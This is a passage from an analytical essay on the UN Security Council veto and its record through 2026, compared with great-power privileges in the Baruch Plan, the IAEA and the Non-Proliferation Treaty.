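The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, a month after the Council first met, against a draft resolution on foreign troops in Lebanon and Syria (Security Council Report's *The Veto*). The figures below come from SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), plus the vetoes of September and October 2026. The figures in the last column are minimums because there may have been other vetoes after the overview's April count.

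| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Of these, on new members | Of these, since 1990 | Minimum total, end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 | 94 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 320 | 60 | 88 | 323 |

The 320 vetoes up to April blocked 263 proposals, since two or three permanent members sometimes vetoed the same one. The table leaves out two more vetoes, cast in private meetings on choosing a secretary-general, because the official record does not name the states that cast them. A permanent member's vote against a proposal counts as a veto only if the proposal had enough support to pass otherwise, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains.

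Nearly a fifth of the vetoes blocked new members, and admitting a member never required a great power to send troops. The Soviet Union blocked applicants because the early Assembly already favoured the West, and each new pro-Western member would have strengthened that tendency. It vetoed Japan's admission in 1952 and again in December 1955, and Japan joined a year later. The United States blocked Vietnam and Angola in the 1970s and Palestine in April 2024.

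Of the two superpowers, only the Soviet Union established a broad reading of the veto within a couple of years by using it on matters other than war and peace. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that both did, but the United States did not cast its first veto until 17 March 1970, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Before then, the United States usually had enough support on the Council to defeat a proposal without a veto. Decolonisation weakened that support, and since 1970 the United States has used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel.

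Since 1990 the United States has cast 27 vetoes, all of them alone. In nine of those votes, all fourteen other members voted in favour, according to SCProcedure's vote tallies. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

The list also makes it possible to check how much each additional veto has cost. From the start of 1956 to April 2026, permanent members vetoed 186 proposals. The United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) opposed all but eleven of them:

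- Britain alone blocked five proposals on Southern Rhodesia, the colony that became Zimbabwe.
- Britain and France together blocked two on their attack on Egypt in 1956, known as the Suez crisis.
- France alone blocked one on the Comoros, where it was keeping the island of Mayotte.
- China alone blocked three, one on the admission of Bangladesh and two on peacekeeping in Guatemala and Macedonia.

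The American and Soviet (later Russian) vetoes alone would therefore have blocked about 94 per cent of the same proposals. Going from two vetoes to five seems to have blocked far fewer additional proposals than the count of voting patterns suggested, because Britain, France and China have mostly vetoed alongside a superpower. The extra vetoes may also have stopped proposals that sponsors never put to a vote. But the record gives little support to the idea that the British and French vetoes paralysed the Council.

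Use of the veto has risen and fallen with relations among the great powers. The 1990s had only ten vetoed drafts, the fewest of any decade. Security Council Report counts 30 in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the next ten years, about three times as many per year. Fourteen of the 37 concerned the civil war in Syria. The veto rules did not change in this period, so the rise must come from the states that use the veto.

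The number of vetoes also understates how often permanent members block action, because governments often abandon a draft when a permanent member threatens to block it. A permanent member with enough allies may not need a veto. In September 2025 two drafts to extend relief from sanctions on Iran each received four votes in favour and nine against, when they needed nine in favour to pass (SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025)). Western states opposed them, but no vote counted as a veto because the drafts lacked the required support anyway.

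### Wars by the permanent members

The veto has protected its holders most directly when they used force themselves. The Soviet Union vetoed draft resolutions on its interventions in Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980. The United States vetoed drafts on its invasions of Grenada and Panama. Between 1982 and 1986 it also vetoed seven proposals on complaints by Nicaragua, whose government it was trying to bring down. The last of these would have called on the United States to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

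The abstention rule for peaceful settlement, which Stalin had accepted at Yalta, was supposed to restrain some of this. Council members complied at first, and the UN's own record of practice includes eight such abstentions between 1946 and 1951, three of them by Britain. But one legal scholar found sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. No court or official enforces the rule. The main concession the other powers won from Stalin on the veto has therefore almost disappeared in practice, without any amendment to the Charter.

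In *Hamstrung by history*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Keith Lowe lists many of these wars and concludes that the permanent members are "more or less free to fight wars whenever they want". He still defends the veto, arguing that it relieved tension and kept the great powers talking instead of walking out, and he credits the UN with some part in preventing another world war.

Whether the veto did more good than harm depends on what the Council would have done without it. The United States and its allies would probably not have gone to war with the Soviet Union over Hungary to enforce a resolution. No veto stopped the League from condemning Japan over Manchuria, yet it still imposed no sanctions. A Council without a veto might often have done the same. In the most dangerous cases, the veto therefore blocked condemnation and perhaps sanctions more than it blocked military intervention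 to help the victim.

The harm done by the veto is easier to see in wars where the permanent member backed one side but did not fight. Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China. Some of the eighteen concerned delivering aid across the border, which did not require anyone to fight Russia.

The Council could still act when no permanent member objected strongly enough to use its veto. It imposed only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, one on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. Britain, France and the United States blocked stronger measures against South Africa. In 1990 the Council authorised the force that drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

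### Acting without the Council

When Malik's return ended the Council's freedom to act on Korea, the United States turned to the General Assembly, where it had a majority. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it meet at short notice and recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. These measures can include armed force after an act of aggression. Any nine Council members (seven before 1965) can vote to refer a matter to the Assembly, because the decision is procedural and the veto does not apply. A majority of the Assembly can also call a session, but any recommendation needs a two-thirds majority of those voting.

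Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council under the Uniting for Peace procedure and five sessions that the Assembly called. The most successful use was probably in 1956. After Britain and France vetoed two drafts on the Suez crisis, the Council referred it to the Assembly, which created a peacekeeping force to supervise their withdrawal. But American financial pressure was a large part of why they left. The Assembly met on Hungary in the same weeks, also after a veto, and could not make the Soviet Union leave. The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend force only once, in 1951 over Korea, and scholars disagree about whether that added anything to the Council's earlier decisions.

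On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Two days later the Council used the same procedure to refer the war to the General Assembly, its first such referral since 1982, and on 2 March 141 states voted to deplore the aggression. The Assembly later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023.

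None of this was binding. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia under their own laws, and many other states kept trading with it. A Council decision would have legally obliged every UN member to take part. That obligation is probably the clearest example of what the veto prevented in 2022, though the League's sanctions on Italy showed that states can ignore such duties.

On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a rule that its president must call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same matter. The state that cast the veto gets priority on the list of speakers but does not have to explain itself, although every such state has chosen to speak so far. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. France and Britain had not used their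 vetoes since 1989, and many American vetoes concern Israel, which the Assembly was already discussing in an emergency session.

The Assembly held thirteen sets of these debates by the end of 2025. There is no sign that they have made vetoes rarer. Permanent members blocked 21 proposals from the start of 2015 until the rule was adopted, about 2.9 a year, and 20 from then until the end of 2025, about 5.4 a year. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza can explain the increase, and there might have been more vetoes without the rule. The rule's clearest effect is that a permanent member has to hear other states' objections in public. On 1 October 2026 the Assembly debated another veto, by China and Russia over Iran (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

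### Deadlock and what remains in force

The Iran case shows how much the effect of a veto depends on the default outcome. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. The negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, so they reversed the default. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to restore them.

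Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025. The sanctions returned on 27 September, after the two drafts to extend relief failed. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia argued that the resolution behind the mechanism had since expired and that the Council no longer had the matter before it.

The mandate of the experts who monitored the sanctions, by contrast, would expire unless the Council renewed it. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend it for a year; 11 members voted in favour and 2 abstained. The sanctions remain in force, but the panel is no longer there to report violations (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Russia had ended the equivalent panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal in March 2024.

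Six weeks later, a disagreement over Western Sahara threatened a UN peacekeeping mission. Morocco annexed most of the former Spanish colony in the 1970s, and since 1991 the UN had kept a mission there to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum, which has never taken place. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed to close the mission by April 2027 and endorse autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. The draft won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it (The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026)). Russia's own draft, to extend the mission for a year, then failed with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) reports that the mandate would therefore run out the next day, months earlier than the American draft had proposed.

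When a Security Council measure has an end date, any permanent member can let it lapse by vetoing its renewal, but when it has none, any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its repeal. The Council put no end date on its 1990 sanctions against Iraq, so the United States and Britain could maintain them for years after other permanent members wanted to relax them. Negotiators who cannot remove a veto can still decide, by including or omitting an end date, whether it can be used to end a measure or to prolong it.

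### Why the permanent members stay the same

The UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members and then ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member. A permanent member can therefore lose the Assembly vote by 192 to 1 and still block an amendment by not ratifying it. It can block any amendment that would change its seat, its veto or Article 108, or that would make a rival a permanent member.

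Permanent members have not always used this power. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. They gave up little, since they kept their vetoes and remained the only permanent members.

No amendment to the UN Charter has ever added or removed a permanent member of the Security Council. Beijing replaced Taipei in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, but both changes were decisions about who would represent an existing member. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have sought permanent seats for decades. Lowe thinks Britain and France are now no greater than a dozen other countries, although both have nuclear weapons and most of those countries don't. Some delegates warned in 1945 that naming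 permanent members would make it hard for the UN to adapt to changes in power.

This is a problem even if one accepts the inclusion argument. If an organisation needs its strongest states and grants them privileges in return for taking part, it should be able to withdraw those privileges from states that decline and grant them to states that rise. Article 108 prevents both. It may have been necessary to reassure the great powers in 1945, because a privilege is worth less if a later majority can remove it, but it tied the privileges to the distribution of power in that year.

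China, Russia and the United States, which cast all the recent vetoes, have not signed either of two voluntary pledges to limit the veto's use. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal has the support of 107 states, but no permanent member other than France has backed it. A similar code of conduct, open to all UN members, has 130 supporters, including Britain and France. Britain agreed only after the drafters limited the promise to "credible" resolutions.

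### Keeping the seat and leaving the rest

The United States has kept its permanent seat on the UN Security Council while withdrawing from much of the surrounding system. President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. An executive order of 4 February 2025 ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and began a review of all US memberships in international organisations. In July the government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, at the end of December 2026. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 organisations, 31 of them connected with the UN. They included the UN's climate treaty and its Peacebuilding Commission, which helps countries recovering from war.

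The memorandum did not include the UN itself. The United States has since continued to draft Security Council resolutions, including those on Iran and Western Sahara. The Charter sets no condition on a permanent seat that would prevent this. Under Article 19, a member two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote in the Assembly, but not its vote or veto in the Council.

These withdrawals give some support to the inclusion argument, because the United States has left bodies where it has no veto and stayed in the one where it does, the Security Council. It has left UNESCO, for example, three times, in 1984, 2018 and 2026, and rejoined twice. But under the January memorandum it also stayed in bodies where it has no veto, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A state may stay where the work matters to it. The veto could be one reason the Security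 Council matters to the United States, and the Council's power to bind other states could be another.

If the purpose of giving a great power special privileges is to secure its general cooperation, the record since 2025 is discouraging. The veto gave the United States a reason to stay on the Security Council, but not to fund health programmes or take part in climate negotiations, and the other members could not respond by threatening its seat.

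The Board of Peace raises the related question of whether a permanent member will create an alternative to the UN. Trump proposed the Board as part of a plan to end the war in Gaza, and on 17 November 2025 the Security Council authorised it to oversee the territory's transition and reconstruction. Thirteen members voted for the measure, Resolution 2803, and Russia and China abstained. The Board's website lists Trump as chairman and describes an international coalition for peace and reconstruction in Gaza. But the Board's charter, which founding members signed in January 2026, does not mention Gaza and gives it a general role in conflicts. The Irish Times' *Gaza deal* (2026) describes its aim as resolving the war in Gaza "and other conflicts".

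The Board's voting rule is more unequal than the Security Council's. Member states decide by majority, but the chairman must approve their decisions, and the charter names Trump as the first chairman. Membership lasts three years, though this limit does not apply to states that contribute more than a billion dollars in the first year. The states that joined include Albania, Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia and Israel. France declined its invitation in January 2026, partly out of concern for the UN's role. A body with one veto can attract members, but other great powers have less reason to join if they would not have a veto too.

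So far the Board has both worked alongside the Council and bypassed it. In November 2026 it reported to the Council that the ceasefire could collapse without swift action (Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026)). On 30 November its Gaza chief, Nickolay Mladenov, briefed the Council by video and then Trump in person, after Israel agreed to the first deployment of an international force (Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026)). The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026) asks whether the UN is sharing the work or handing over its responsibilities without enough control.

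Voeten's model of outside options fits this case well. The United States could have acted in Gaza without the Council, so Russia and China had less to gain from a veto. It still sought the Council's approval, presumably because this made it easier for other governments to send troops and money. The permanent seat kept the United States in the UN, and its power outside the UN let it get a mandate for a body it largely controls.

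### What the statistical studies can and cannot test

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected data on 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals by states. They then tested which features of states, organisations and world politics were associated with withdrawal. States left more often when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalist governments, a popular explanation after Brexit, were not the main factor.

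These findings help to explain the decisions to leave by Japan in 1933 and the United States in 2025, both of which disagreed strongly with most other members. They also suggest that a veto might keep states in an organisation by protecting those with divergent preferences from being outvoted, and by preventing a first important departure that others might follow. The study did not test either effect. Withdrawals were also rare, with about 200 across almost 500 organisations in seven decades, so it is not very surprising that the five states with a veto have all stayed in the UN.

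In later work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that organisations usually survive withdrawals. This counts against the strongest version of the first claim, that losing a great power is enough to bring an organisation down, though an organisation can continue to exist formally and achieve very little.

*Death of International Organizations* (2020), by the international relations scholar Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, tracks more than 500 organisations founded between 1815 and 2015. More than a third had ceased to exist by 2015, so international organisations are less permanent than many scholars had assumed. In a companion article of 2021, she found that outside shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause of organisations ceasing to exist, and that new organisations, small ones and those without central structures were the most vulnerable. By these standards the UN, with its near-universal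 membership and large secretariat, would have had good prospects even with a weaker veto. The League also had a secretariat and dozens of members, but it was less than twenty years old when the Second World War began.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a veto on whether a great power stays in an organisation. The victors of 1945 gave themselves vetoes, but they also had other reasons to support an organisation they had designed, so they might have stayed without vetoes. The same five states have held the vetoes ever since, so no one can compare a permanent member's behaviour before and after losing one. When the People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971, it entered the UN and gained a veto at the same time, so the two effects cannot be separated.

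Comparing the League with the UN does not solve this, because so much else changed at the same time. The United States had nuclear weapons in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, which made war between them far more dangerous regardless of the Charter. The United States also abandoned its interwar policy of avoiding military commitments. It joined NATO in 1949 and kept troops in Europe, giving France the kind of guarantee that the Senate had let lapse in 1920. Either change could explain why the great powers avoided another world war, and the change in American policy could also explain why the United States joined the UN and stayed.

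## Attempts to control dangerous technology with and without great-power privileges

The great powers' privileges in the UN have never changed, but the privileges they received in attempts to control new technologies have varied more. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international body that could punish any state, with no veto to block the punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later exempted the great powers from most of their restrictions. Intelsat, a consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave the United States a majority of the votes and later took it away.

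| | Baruch Plan | IAEA and NPT | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to be inside | The United States and the Soviet Union | Both superpowers, and the states that could build a bomb next | The United States, and the countries its callers wanted to reach |
| Privilege on offer | Nothing permanent, though the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process | Reserved board seats, and permission for five states to keep nuclear weapons | Votes in proportion to investment, with 61 per cent for the United States |
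| Who joined | Nobody, because the plan never became a treaty | Both superpowers at once, France and China in 1992, India, Israel and Pakistan never | The United States and its allies at once, the Soviet Union in 1991 |
| What the body could do | – | Inspect most states and report breaches, but not disarm a great power | Build and run a worldwide network |

### The plan to own the atom

Any agreement on atomic weapons in 1946 needed both the United States, which had the only bombs, and the Soviet Union, the state most likely to build them next. In December 1945 their foreign ministers and Britain's agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada. The Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages. The Soviet government wanted it to answer on matters of security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.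 *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the result as a trade in which each side accepted the other's condition. The two sides later deadlocked over both conditions.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the American preparations. His committee relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Their physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

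The consultants started from the fact that reactors for electricity and reactors for bombs use the same ores and much the same equipment. A treaty that merely banned atomic weapons would therefore leave every country with the means to make them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as excerpted by Atomic Archive, calls reliance on such a ban unrealistic and offers no hope that inspectors could make it safe. Inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant it was entitled to run.

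The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. If anyone else operated one, that alone would prove a violation. The Authority would also do research on explosives, so that its staff could recognise a secret weapons programme. Countries could run their own power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Fuel cannot be denatured in this way, although the consultants believed it could.

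The Acheson-Lilienthal Report offered no state a voting privilege. Its plan was meant to reduce what a great power would lose if international control of atomic energy collapsed. An international Authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if every government seized the plants on its own soil, none would have an overwhelming lead. A veto would instead have changed which states could cause such a collapse.

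The report also contained nothing on punishment. The consultants thought of the Authority as a warning system. They estimated that a government would need about a year after seizing a plant to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other governments time to respond, by conventional war if necessary. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told the consultants that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council.

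*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a plan under which the United States would keep a temporary advantage. In the accompanying letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or on any particular date. The consultants expected the advantage to end, and according to Atomic Archive, nearly everything that gave the United States its preferred position would be gone once the plan was in full operation.

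### Baruch's demand and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept most of the design but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishment for violations. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the punishments, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time, but Truman approved them.

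Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946 that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) prints the speech. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that the Council could spend those months in debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

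Baruch's proposal gave up the veto for atomic matters. A year earlier, American negotiators had insisted on a veto over the use of force, partly to satisfy the Senate. When Baruch briefed the senators responsible for atomic energy, they seemed to welcome the idea. They presumably expected the violator to be the Soviet Union, in which case the United States would lose little by giving up its veto.

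Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and two committees under the Security Council would exchange scientific information and oversee the agreement. The veto would apply to everything. In July Gromyko said it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. Soviet negotiators had made the same argument in 1944.

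### Abstention in 1946, veto in 1948

The Soviet Union both abstained on the Baruch Plan and vetoed it, in different bodies and eighteen months apart. Some accounts report the abstention and others the veto.

On 30 December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission voted on a report that adopted the main American proposals, including the rule against vetoes. A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reports ten votes in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, gives the same figures. The commission decided by majority, so a Soviet vote against would not have stopped the report.

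The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* dates this vote to 31 December, but that was the day the report went to the Security Council. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the most detailed study of the case's lessons for new technology, places the vote in the Security Council and describes the abstentions as an effective veto. Both claims are wrong, because the vote was not held in the Council and an abstention there does not block anything.

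The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's main findings on 22 June 1948, when the United States asked the Security Council to approve them. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) shows that American officials had planned for a veto. They told their delegation what to do after one, called a favourable Soviet vote unlikely, and listed drawing the world's attention to the Soviet refusal among their aims. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan that November by 40 votes to 6.

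None of these votes could have put the plan into effect, and even the 1948 veto blocked only an endorsement of it. The plan needed a treaty, and neither the commission nor the Council could make the Soviet Union sign one.

### Whether the veto caused the failure

The Soviet Union might have signed if Baruch had left the veto alone. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto deserved the attention it received and call it "probably strategically worthless". They follow critics of the time such as Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace.

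If the Soviet Union had joined and then seized a plant, the result would have depended on whether the other members were willing to fight, with or without a veto. A Soviet veto could have stopped the Security Council from ordering punishment, but the other members could have gone to war without an order. If there had been no veto, the Council could have ordered punishment, but it would still have had to ask the same governments to fight. An American memorandum to the commission came close to conceding this when it pointed out that the Charter already allowed self-defence against armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one.

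Calling the veto worthless is a little too strong, because there are punishments short of war, and a binding order might have brought reluctant states into an embargo. A veto could also have protected a small ally of the Soviet Union, which was a more realistic target for force. The Soviet government also had reason to worry about precedent, because it was usually in the minority at the UN. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, thought Moscow saw Baruch's demand as an attack on the basis of the postwar settlement.

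But if the veto mattered so little in a war, the United States could have conceded the point without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had told the public so often how important the issue was that he could no longer compromise. There may have been an opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could make decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". Baruch had resigned on 4 January 1947, so his successors were mostly at fault for not exploring what this meant, although Wu blames Baruch. The offer concerned inspection and control, and did not change the veto over punishment.

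Even with a compromise on the veto, the two governments would still have had a harder disagreement about the order of events. The American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and ended with the disposal of American bombs. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned a great deal in the early stages, given up very little, and then abandoned the process. The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, was about the stages.

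The Americans had their own reasons for this order. Their army had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Bechhoefer later wrote that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". American negotiators never specified when the United States would give up its bombs, and the commission could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. By 1948 the Soviet Union was offering to begin the ban and the controls at the same time, but still rejected the majority's plan for the controls.

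Secrecy was another obstacle. Inspectors who could reassure Washington that the Soviet Union had no hidden bomb programme would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring system that would have satisfied both governments. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside interference or control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

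The Soviet Union was also building a bomb. Stalin committed fully to the project after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Four decades later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone ahead with the Soviet bomb, knowing that Truman would keep the American ones (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe). The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

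The Soviet Union built a bomb sooner than American officials expected. Their estimates had ranged from five to twenty-five years, so they thought they had time to insist on their own terms. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They judge that the failure had more than enough causes and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as military equality between the two powers or Stalin dying in 1945. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

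The Baruch Plan is poor evidence that a body fails because it denies great powers a veto. If it stayed out, the Soviet Union could have its own bomb within a few years. Joining meant giving that up and letting foreigners own its uranium and run its plants, and a Security Council veto would have made up for little of this. The case suggests that a veto is a weaker inducement to join when membership requires a state to give up the source of its security, which UN membership did not require in 1945.

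### Unequal status in the nuclear treaties

Later efforts brought in the great powers by asking much less of them. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread peaceful uses of atomic energy. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had bombs too. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the IAEA, which began work in 1957, as a weaker version of the Authority that Baruch had proposed. The IAEA would not own the world's uranium, which had proved too common for anyone to monopolise.

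The Soviet Union first dismissed Eisenhower's programme as propaganda, but it then helped to write the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An American report in the National Security Archive records that twelve governments met in Washington from February to April 1956 and adopted a draft unanimously after eighteen sessions. They did not have to settle the questions that had defeated the UN Atomic Energy Commission, because the new agency would check that countries did not use its help for military purposes, and a state that already had bombs could keep making them.

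The IAEA's statute gives the technological leaders a mild privilege. The Board of Governors now has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 of the seats, ten with the member states "most advanced" in atomic technology and three with the most advanced states in regions that the ten do not cover. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22. No governor has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

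This arrangement avoids one of the Security Council's problems, because the statute sets a qualification for seats instead of listing countries. It is also easier to change, since two-thirds of the members can bring an amendment into force and no great power can block it alone. After China joined in 1984, the members raised the number of seats for the most advanced states from nine to ten. In practice, mostly the same countries hold these seats every year, and the Board itself decides which states are advanced enough.

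The Board can cut off the agency's help to a violator, and the General Conference can suspend the violator's membership rights if the Board recommends it. For anything stronger, the Board has to report the case to the Security Council. The veto applies there, so it survived at the stage where Baruch had most wanted to remove it in 1946.

The NPT, which came into force in 1970, made the inequality much greater. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had done so are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, although only one of them had the bomb in 1945.

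| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them, but not give them to others | May not make or acquire them |
| IAEA inspection | Voluntary | Compulsory for all their peaceful nuclear activities |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same |
| Amendments to the treaty | Each can block them | Can block them only while on the IAEA's Board |

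Other states accepted these terms for several reasons. The treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. Many already had the protection of a nuclear ally. The treaty was also to last 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it, and this gave the non-nuclear states some leverage over the nuclear states' promise to disarm. They gave up most of that leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

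Exemption from a treaty's main obligation is a different privilege from a veto. It gives a great power almost no reason to stay out, because membership requires very little of it. Even so, France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, more than two decades after it had offered them the same status as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France said it would behave as if it were a member. China, according to many accounts, helped Pakistan's bomb programme in the meantime. The treaty lasted without them, but China's absence probably did harm.

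About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty was only part of the reason. American alliances removed one motive for countries such as West Germany and Japan to build weapons, and the United States put heavy pressure on others not to. But near-universal membership made a new weapons programme a breach of international law almost everywhere, and gave inspectors a routine reason to visit.

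India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty cannot admit them as nuclear-weapon states without an amendment, because it reserves that status for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It therefore ties privilege to the distribution of power in a particular year, as the UN Charter did. Summerscales writes that the treaty legitimised the weapons programmes of France, India and Pakistan, which had received peaceful nuclear help, but of the three it legitimised only France's. Iraq was a member, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but they did not discover its large secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

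North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving immediately. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving, but it sets no penalty. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

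The veto alone does not explain the delay. From 2006 to 2017, the Council repeatedly tightened the sanctions without a single vote against, and North Korea went on building its arsenal. The remaining option was a war that could have destroyed Seoul, the South Korean capital, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Removing the veto does not make governments willing to fight a war when war is the only effective sanction, which fits Zaidi and Dafoe's argument about 1946 fairly well.

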